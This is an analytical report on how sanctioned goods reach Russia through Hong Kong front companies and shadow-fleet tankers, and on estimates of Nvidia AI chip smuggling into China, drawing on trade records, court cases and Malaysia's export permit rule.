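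Blacklisting individual companies has achieved less. A new company can register in Hong Kong within 48 hours, and the city's government enforces only UN sanctions. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, examined 55 Hong Kong companies that sent at least $55 million of sanctioned critical goods to Russia between the start of 2024 and February 2025. Of the 55 companies, 38 per cent were founded after the invasion. Governments had already sanctioned 31 per cent of the 55, but most of those founded in 2023 and 2024 were still unsanctioned when StateWatch published its findings in October 2025.

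The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) describes a network involving Sinno Electronics, which had supplied Russian customers for years. The company went on the Entity List in June 2022 and on the Treasury's own blacklist that September. It changed its name to Sinno Group but kept using the old one in public, and it sponsored Russia's largest electronics exhibition in April 2024.

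BIS added three linked companies, Allparts, Maxtronic and Avtex, to the Entity List on 12 April 2023. Two others, Align and Avinex, had registered a week earlier, so the network needed no time to replace the listed companies. Avinex later shipped nearly $5 million of integrated circuits to Russia, slightly more than the $4.5 million the Treasury attributes to Maxtronic and Avtex together. The network may have been warned of the listing or may have registered new companies routinely. The Treasury thinks Sinno probably kept a reserve list of companies.

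A company that replaces a sanctioned broker needs very little. A New York Times investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024) described four companies that shared an apparently empty seventh-floor office in Hong Kong and had acquired millions of restricted chips and sensors for Russian military technology companies. Reuters visited Align's address and found a mouldy room stacked with hundreds of letters from the city's companies registry. Kossek and Stewart noticed the same turnover among the Russian companies that buy the goods.

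Listings still hinder the network, because the new company has to open a bank account and persuade suppliers to deal with it, and both became harder after December 2023. But these delays did not stop the trade, since the Treasury documented thousands of shipments by these companies. Governments were still adding Hong Kong companies to sanctions lists in 2026, when the UK government's *Sanctions Notice Russia 5 May 2026* (2026) listed a logistics firm there.

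Even a successor that needs official approval may get it quickly. RFA's *One US-sanctioned Hong Kong company disappears, another takes its place* (2024) reports that Horsemart, which had close ties to the vanished company's Chinese parent, won a Hong Kong government contract worth about $5 million. A person familiar with the approval process said it normally takes more than a year and could not explain how a start-up had been approved so quickly. Suppliers do a similar check on front companies that want to buy servers, but the US government can punish those suppliers.

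### Nvidia servers for Russia

Some of the goods Russia obtained through intermediaries were controlled AI chips. Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported $322 million of technology goods to Russia in 2024, many of them Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, according to trade data quoted by The Economist. That is more than India's electronics exports to Russia in June and August 2024 combined, so Shreya may explain much of the surge if customs officers classified the servers as electronics.

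Indian exports collapsed in September 2024, before the United States blacklisted Shreya in October, so the blacklisting cannot have caused the fall. The warning to the banks is a better explanation. Comparing the months before and after the blacklisting would have shown no effect, even though pressure on the hub had apparently worked weeks earlier.

Nobody has published a full account of who replaced Shreya, but Chinese resellers have since advertised Nvidia servers to Russian buyers. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* examined Foshan Runli Technology, a company in southern China that runs a Russian-language Telegram channel. The company has posted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips since November 2025. On 12 October 2026 it offered 80 servers with B300 chips, which it said were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong.

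The offer is weak evidence of a sale. Eighty such servers would have been worth about $200 million at the prices resellers were then asking in Shenzhen, and a dealer who really had them could have sold them in China. Many middlemen there were advertising servers they did not own. However, WireScreen found trade records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years.

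In November 2026, a US rule extended licence requirements to Malaysia and four other countries. On 19 November, the seller Runli told customers that having chips in stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed a legal re-export. US law had already banned sending those chips to Russia, so a Russian buyer's legal position had hardly changed. The rule seems to have made Runli more cautious, or at least given it a reason to ask for more money. Neither effect shows that supply fell, and the rule was only days old at the time.

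### Blacklisted oil tankers

Oil tankers are expensive and take years to build, whereas a shell company can be replaced for almost nothing. Russia exports much of its oil on a "shadow fleet", made up largely of old tankers with obscure owners and no mainstream Western insurance. If action against intermediaries works best when they are hard to replace, blacklisting tankers should reduce these exports.

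By December 2025 the allies had blacklisted 621 tankers, but Russia's seaborne oil exports that month were 11.3 per cent higher than a year before, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026). Dodonov and colleagues had reported a year-on-year fall of 5.4 per cent for November. Exports over the two months were about 3 per cent above the previous year's level, so any effect on volume was too small to see or very short.

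Russian oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel less than the North Sea benchmark between 2023 and 2025, according to *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026). The discount came from longer voyages to India and the bargaining power of the few remaining buyers. It widened to $21.30 in December 2025, about a third of the world price, and Russia received $41.30 a barrel. The *KSE Institute Russia Chartbook* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and Talalaievskyi, 2026) links the drop in prices to US sanctions on two Russian oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, and to an oversupplied market, so it is hard to say how much the tanker listings contributed.

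The war in Iran then outweighed these effects. Hilgenstock and colleagues report that the price of Russian oil rose from $43.70 in January 2026 to $95.10 in April. The allies kept sanctioning tankers during 2026, but the disruption to world energy supplies stopped them from taking stronger measures against Russian exports, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026).

Tankers are an imperfect test, because the allies wanted to cut Russia's income while keeping its oil exports going, to avoid a world shortage. The owner of a listed ship can also keep using it to carry oil if a buyer, a port and an insurer are willing to ignore the list, much as Viktor Bout kept flying the same aircraft after losing their registrations. According to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, seven Russian shipping companies have Hong Kong subsidiaries that control 31 vessels, and three of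 the seven are under Western sanctions.

Blacklisting a reseller has the same limit if the reseller already holds the servers, because it can still sell them to anyone who ignores the list. A tanker can carry oil repeatedly, but a reseller has to buy each new batch of servers from Nvidia's customers, who must obey the list.

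## Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled to China

Researchers could track Russia's sanctioned imports month by month in customs records, but smuggled AI chips are harder to track. Customs codes are too broad to separate servers full of Nvidia chips from ordinary servers, and smugglers often misdeclare the goods. Most estimates therefore start from court papers, press reports and dealers' claims. These estimates give a rough idea of the size of the trade, but they could show that action against brokers or trading hubs had worked only if smuggling fell very sharply.

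### How Epoch AI counts diverted chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total once from diversions and once from sales.

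Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from 12 cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, ranging from a student with six chips to the Super Micro scheme. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case arrived, and that between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also subtracts about a fifth to allow for errors in the reports.

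The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that turns up in public allegations:

all smuggled chips = credible allegations / detection rate

A simplified version of the sum uses the midpoint of each range, which leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents of credible allegations.

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |
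| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's main text puts the detection rate at 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 per cent, but a footnote puts it at 10 to 60 per cent with almost the same median. Using 60 per cent instead of 80 as the upper end hardly changes the central estimate of smuggling but raises the low end by about a third. Epoch AI's own simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

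There is no direct evidence for any of these detection rates. Epoch AI drew on research that found about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. It also argues that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler often uncover earlier deals, which is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drug seizures. But tax inspectors can demand a company's accounts, and American investigators can't do that in China, so a rate near 10 per cent is quite possible.

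Megaspeed accounts for about two-fifths of the alleged total, and the case against it has become less clear since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, though those chips may not have come from Megaspeed. With a detection rate of 25 per cent, the simplified sum gives a total of 435,000 if Megaspeed sent no chips to China and 790,000 if it sent all 50,000.

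Grunewald cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, alleging that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If true, this would raise the low end of Epoch AI's plausible range, which is 211,000 chips for all smugglers through 2025. But some of the 240,000 may have moved in 2026, and Epoch AI may have already counted some of them.

### How Epoch AI counts sales in China

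Epoch AI's resale estimate for 2024 multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Typical values from these ranges would be about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Since Epoch AI thinks dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, the total would be roughly 146,000. The full simulation tends to give a higher total because a few very large dealers sell far more than the typical one.

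For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range to 20–200 dealers, because journalists had reported less about how many dealers there were and the market could have grown or shrunk. It also allowed for bigger dealers between April and July, when one seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. The resale estimate for both years combined is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

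Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging a random draw from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both estimates have a long upper tail. A draw of 400,000 from one is often paired with a draw of well over a million from the other, which raises the average.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because an overestimate in one often offsets an underestimate in the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. Epoch AI also accepts that the $1 billion of sales the Financial Times reported in 2025 may include servers from the Super Micro scheme. The true range is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the total exceeds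 300,000, although its own range leaves about a 5% chance that it is below 290,000.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

In June 2025, CNAS made the first detailed estimate: about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated smuggling through shell companies and cloud companies, using press reports for the number of sellers and the size of their orders.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single cards. The stock that sellers mentioned averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. The total could be too high because several middlemen may advertise the same machine, as Shenzhen's brokers seem to have done in 2026, and some listings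 may be fake. It could also be too low because large sales seldom go through public listings.

In October 2023, the researchers had forecast an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later figure is 11 times higher, largely because journalists had since found much bigger deals.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the China-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It uses CNAS's figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025. The table gives the three estimates as Epoch AI compares them, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

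| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers dealt in newer chips. ChinaTalk counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so an estimate depends almost as much on which chips were smuggled as on how many.

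The three estimates are not independent, so agreement between them adds little to what each one shows alone. Epoch AI took its number of dealers for 2024 and its usual range of sales per dealer from CNAS, while ChinaTalk took CNAS's whole total for 2024. CNAS researchers and ChinaTalk's analyst also commented on Epoch AI's work. All three estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations, either directly or through CNAS. If the dealers who spoke to journalists exaggerated their sales, all three are too high.

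Repeated estimates can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't identify it. It could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents, which measure different things.

ChinaTalk attempted a separate check. It added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote compute, and estimated China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who worked from the needs of Chinese AI models got nearly the same number. This agreement supports the total, but it is poor evidence on smuggling, because the first total would still be about 2.4 million without any smuggled chips, well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

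### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

The best evidence from outside the newspapers comes from mirror statistics, which compare two countries' records of the same trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

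Smuggling could easily produce such a gap, because traders have reason to hide the goods from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese officials, who have mostly allowed the trade. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that arrived from another Asian country labelled "electric components", and whose owners planned to send them on to a third country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports the seizure of 72 more servers, worth S$16.7 million, that were declared as "computer components". These shipments are examples of mislabelling, but together they are worth less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap, so they don't explain where the servers behind it came from.

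Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist. But many of those chips went into real data centres.

There are also innocent explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | Why the records would differ | How much it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | China generally records imports by where the goods were made. If a Malaysian-made server travels through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore. | Possibly a large part |
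| Product codes | The two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, for example as a server and as computer parts. | Possibly a large part |
| Goods in transit | Malaysia may not count goods that only pass through an airport or a free trade zone as its exports. | Possibly a large part |
| Freight and insurance | Import values include them and export values usually don't. | A few per cent |
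| Timing | Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. | Little over two years |

The first three could be large enough to matter. Most of them should have applied before smuggling grew, so the gap in earlier years is a good test of whether smuggling is the main cause. If the gap was already wide in 2021, smuggling probably isn't. If it opened after the controls of October 2023, smuggling becomes much more likely, although server factories have also been expanding in Malaysia. Some of the missing exports may also be ordinary servers that can be sold without a licence.

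The larger cases in Epoch AI's list work out at roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would therefore represent 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, or between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's central estimate. The number would be lower if traders declared black-market prices to Chinese customs. This amount is plausible for a single hub, and it makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe. It doesn't rule out much higher estimates, because chips that smugglers mislabel on both sides, or send through other countries, leave no gap.

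### Chips named in shipping papers and contracts

C4ADS (2026) counted only chips named in documents. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or China. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, close to the price of a single server.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) values the 56 restricted chips in the university contracts at $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips, roughly 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Smugglers who described their chips as "computer components" would not appear in its shipping data, so the 50 shipments probably come from careless or small traders.

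Costello (2026) examined a much larger sample of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records, and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. These records are good evidence that banned chips reach the People's Liberation Army, and Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but didn't stop the purchases. However, a published tender shows that an institution wanted a chip, but doesn't always prove that it received one.

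Records like these could show smugglers changing routes. If Malaysian shipments became rarer after enforcement action there and Indian ones became more common, that would suggest displacement, much as Virginia's falling share of traced guns did. But fifty shipments over three years are too few to show this, because a fall from ten shipments a year to five could easily be chance.

### Could the estimates show the effect of a strike?

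Epoch AI estimates that between 189,000 and 1.29 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China in 2025. If an estimate for 2026 had the same relative uncertainty and its errors were unrelated to those for 2025, its central figure would have to be about three-quarters lower for researchers to be 95 per cent confident that smuggling had fallen at all. If Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is right, stopping a scheme as large as the alleged Super Micro one (141,000 H100-equivalents) would have cut smuggling that year by less than a third.

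Using the same method and assumptions every year would cancel some of the errors but introduce another, because a crackdown changes the detection rate. Suppose smuggling halves from 400,000 chips to 200,000 while better investigation raises the detection rate from 25 to 50 per cent. Public allegations would cover 100,000 chips in both years. A researcher who assumed a 25 per cent detection rate throughout would estimate 400,000 both times and conclude that the crackdown had failed.

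Prosecutions can raise the estimates by revealing smuggling that had already happened. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro charges became public. Recent smuggling is undercounted until investigators and journalists uncover it, so a comparison made today would probably show fewer known cases in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, whether or not smuggling had fallen.

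Epoch AI also publishes quarterly estimates, but they can't show whether action against a broker or trading hub in the middle of a period reduced smuggling, because Epoch AI did not observe the quarters separately. It divided its 2024 total according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced a quarter earlier, and its 2025 total according to when the H20 restriction was in force.

Customs records are more promising because governments publish them monthly, but the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records could mislead. Over the two years, China recorded an average of about $158 million a month of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded about $25 million. If a permit rule deterred only honest exporters, China's figure would fall by 16 per cent to $133 million and Malaysia's would fall to zero, but the gap would still be $133 million.

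A better measure would be China's recorded imports of servers from all the likely hubs combined, because smuggling that moved from Malaysia to Thailand would not change the total. Researchers could look for a drop in the months after each action and compare it with the change in imports of other electronics. This would work only while Chinese importers declare the goods honestly, and China's own restrictions on the H20 and H200 have given them a reason to stop doing so.

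### What else changed in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of total smuggling for 2026. Even a good estimate would be hard to interpret, because several other changes affected demand for smuggled chips at the same time as US enforcement.

The H20 was China's main legal source of Nvidia chips before April 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by then, equal to 224,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 15,000 a month. Losing three months' supply would have left a shortage of about 45,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the 44,000 that Epoch AI derives from the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in smuggled chips over the same period, though the match may be a coincidence. The comparison understates the loss, since the H20 is much better at running trained models than its raw speed implies.

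Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. China then discouraged purchases of the H20, which may have revived the demand. Malaysia introduced its export permits in July too, so either the permits or the US change could have caused any drop in smuggling through Malaysia that summer. An estimate for the whole year can't separate their effects.

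Growth in the world supply of AI chips can increase smuggling even when enforcement reduces the smugglers' share. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that computing power from AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, so the smugglers' share of the world's new chips hardly changed. If they had kept that share for another year, they would have moved about 1.6 million. Enforcement that halved their share would have prevented the smuggling of about 800,000 H100-equivalents, but the total would still have been 65 per cent higher than in 2025.

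Chinese-made chips may also replace smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from Huawei, which is twice its figure for smuggling. It is unsure whether the chips perform as well as their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By comparison, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A good or bad year for Huawei could therefore change the demand for smuggled chips by as much as a major enforcement action changes their supply.

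Remote compute also grew. According to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs*, people in the Chinese AI industry said US pressure had made smuggling harder and was pushing companies to take their data abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips. ChinaTalk estimates remote compute at about a million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). None of the smuggling estimates includes it.

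The H200 is the largest uncertainty in 2026. EconoTimes (2026) reports, citing US records, that officials approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland since December 2025. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

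An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years. If Beijing let these chips in, smugglers would lose many customers within weeks and prices in Shenzhen would probably fall, regardless of how effective US enforcement had been.

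## AI chip prosecutions and controls on trading hubs

The total number of smuggled chips is too uncertain to show what any one enforcement action achieved. Court cases are more useful because they describe the smuggling that was interrupted and sometimes what the buyers did next. Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought at least eight cases over suspected diversion of AI chips. The table lists the main ones.

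| Made public | Target | Alleged value | Alleged route | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Three men in Singapore | $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Fraud charges, with a fourth executive charged later |
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals near Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | Malaysia and Singapore | One prison sentence of a year and a day, apparently in this case |
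| November 2025 | Four people linked to Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips, and $3.9 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four arrests, two later shipments stopped |
| December 2025 | Hao Global of Texas, its owner and two others | At least $160 million | US warehouses to Hong Kong and China | Owner and company pleaded guilty, the other two not guilty |
| March 2026 | Three people linked to Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Taiwan, then a Southeast Asian buyer | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
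| August 2026 | Nine people in Taiwan, including an Nvidia manager | 130 B300 servers, about $70 million at US prices | Taiwan to China | Nine people charged |
| October 2026 | Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested |

The eighth case concerns orders for 1,250 servers that were supposedly for Thailand, and the orders fell through.

Most of the claims in these cases are still allegations, and the firmest facts come from guilty pleas. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. A year later, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the outside broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*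 (2026). *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) describes the one-year sentence in the California case.

A guilty plea establishes only what that defendant did, so it doesn't prove that all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China or that Sun's co-defendants are guilty. Some of the remaining charges may also fail. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that one ruling has already excluded key evidence.

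### Whether buyers found another supplier

Some arrests came too late to interrupt the alleged smuggling. Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, allegedly sent restricted servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. One order was for 27 servers for a total of about $7.6 million. At that price, the payments would have bought about 63 servers a month.

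Earthmade's customers therefore had up to two years to find another supplier. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, so buyers as a group had other suppliers. Nobody has traced where Lui's customers went. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, a buyer that would pay almost any price to replace him.

The Singapore arrests came while the trade was busy. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that police acted on an anonymous tip. The men sent Dell and Super Micro servers to Malaysia and had allegedly misled suppliers about who would use them. Singapore's law minister did not know whether the servers had gone further, and said the case was not directly about US export controls.

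Within three months of the arrests in Singapore, the alleged Super Micro scheme sent at least $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks, more than the value of the whole Singapore case. Buyers switching suppliers after the arrests could explain this. But in the same weeks, the United States restricted the H20, and buyers in Thailand expected to need US licences from May. Either could have caused the rush even without the arrests.

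In the Texas case, some buyers allegedly had more than one supplier from the start. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong in New York and Benlin Yuan in Virginia conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. People working for Gong allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", in US warehouses. A buyer with several American contacts can turn to the others if one is imprisoned.

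Replacing the chips may have been harder. When federal agents detained some of them, Yuan allegedly discussed making up a story to get them released, which would have been a large risk to take if he could easily have bought more. Agents seized over $50 million of chips. If those were part of the $160 million that Hsu and others exported or tried to export, the seizures stopped nearly a third. The Wire China reported that on the day the Justice Department announced the case, the US government also said it would allow sales to China of a chip that made up much of the haul. This gave buyers the prospect of replacing an illegal supplier with a legal one, although Beijing has since kept most of those chips out.

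The Florida defendants allegedly completed two exports, totalling 400 A100s, between October 2024 and January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says that law enforcement disrupted the next two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. Little is publicly known about the buyers, and the scheme was too small for its end to have a visible effect on prices.

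Taiwan's case has the most promising target, because insiders who can get an order past a supplier's checks are much scarcer than dealers. Prosecutors in Keelung described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure and also charged Super Micro employees, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the 130 servers allegedly entered China, so 56 did not. Shenzhen prices more than doubled between April and October 2026, and resellers ran out of stock. The buyers therefore probably struggled to replace those 56 servers, although so few could not have caused the price rise.

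### The Super Micro case

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, and a manager in its Taiwan office, Steven Chang, told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, which servers to order. Super Micro shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that Company-1 provided 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025.

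The defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to get past Super Micro's compliance team. In an August 2025 audit, the team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China. That December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

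Bloomberg's sources identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and say Alibaba was one of several final customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement or any business with OBON, which Bloomberg could not reach. One source said OBON had also supplied servers to Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that denies any part in smuggling. Some of the $2.5 billion of servers may therefore have stayed in Thailand.

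If the identification is right, OBON's import records show how a front company reacts when its main supplier stops delivering.

| Date | Action on shipments to Company-1 | OBON's imports of AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audited the customer and paused shipments | Fell steeply |
| Early 2025 | The pause had ended | Began to recover |
| April–May 2025 | Super Micro paused shipments briefly in April | Climbed steeply |
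| Mid-2025 | None reported | Slowed |
| August 2025 | Second audit, then a BIS request to hold all shipments | Not reported |

The records cover all of OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers, not only Super Micro's machines, so the steep fall in late 2024 suggests that OBON could not quickly switch to Dell or another maker. This supports the idea that front companies have trouble winning a new supplier's trust, though OBON may have chosen to wait for the pause to end.

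The BIS hold was still in force when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in March 2026. If Company-1's purchases ran evenly from January 2024 to August 2025, it bought about $125 million of servers a month. At that rate, the hold would have kept about $900 million of servers from it in seven months. This figure doesn't subtract any servers that its Chinese customers may have found elsewhere.

Prices provide a rough check on whether enforcement reduced smuggling. Mark-ups on smuggled chips were apparently no higher in late 2025 than earlier that year, although BIS had cut off the largest known channel some months before. Either customers had found other suppliers or the servers delivered earlier had met their needs for a while. The big price rises began in 2026, and traders linked them partly to the March arrests. Perhaps the arrests frightened other suppliers more than BIS's unannounced hold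 had, but demand was also growing fast.

The deterrent effect could grow if Sun cooperates. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testify when prosecutors ask. Taiwan suspects that smugglers have sent Nvidia chips to China through Japan, according to a Straits Times headline, which suggests that investigators are looking beyond Southeast Asia.

### Malaysia's permit rule

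Malaysia placed controls on its own trading hub in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring permits to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or ship them through the country to other destinations. Anyone planning such a shipment must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of monthly trade before and after the permit rule. The known gap between Chinese and Malaysian records covers 2024 and 2025 together, so it cannot show whether trade changed in July 2025. The two-year total of China's recorded server imports from Malaysia is consistent with steady trade of $158 million a month, or with about $205 million a month until July 2025 and nothing afterwards. Even monthly figures would be hard to interpret, because Washington also lifted its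 restriction on the H20 that July. The modest mark-ups in late 2025 suggest that the permits had not caused a serious shortage.

The two large seizures of 2026 are better evidence of how smugglers reacted.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers seized | 72 | 30 |
| Customs' valuation | About $13 million | $12.2 million |
| Value per server | About $180,000 | About $407,000 |
| False description | Computer components | Electric components |
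| Place | Free trade zone, Kuala Lumpur airport | Free trade zone, Kuala Lumpur airport |

Customs officials believe one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, according to the Associated Press. After losing 72 servers, the syndicate apparently tried the same airport again 19 weeks later with almost the same false label. The rule gave customs officers legal grounds to seize the goods but did not make the syndicate change its route.

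The syndicate could probably afford the loss. In October 2026 a B300 server sold in Shenzhen for about $2 million more than its US price, so the profit on seven of them would have covered the value of the June seizure. Both shipments were only passing through Malaysia, which customs said the syndicate listed as a transit point to avoid restrictions on the next leg. Smugglers therefore use the hub to disguise a shipment's history even when they buy nothing there.

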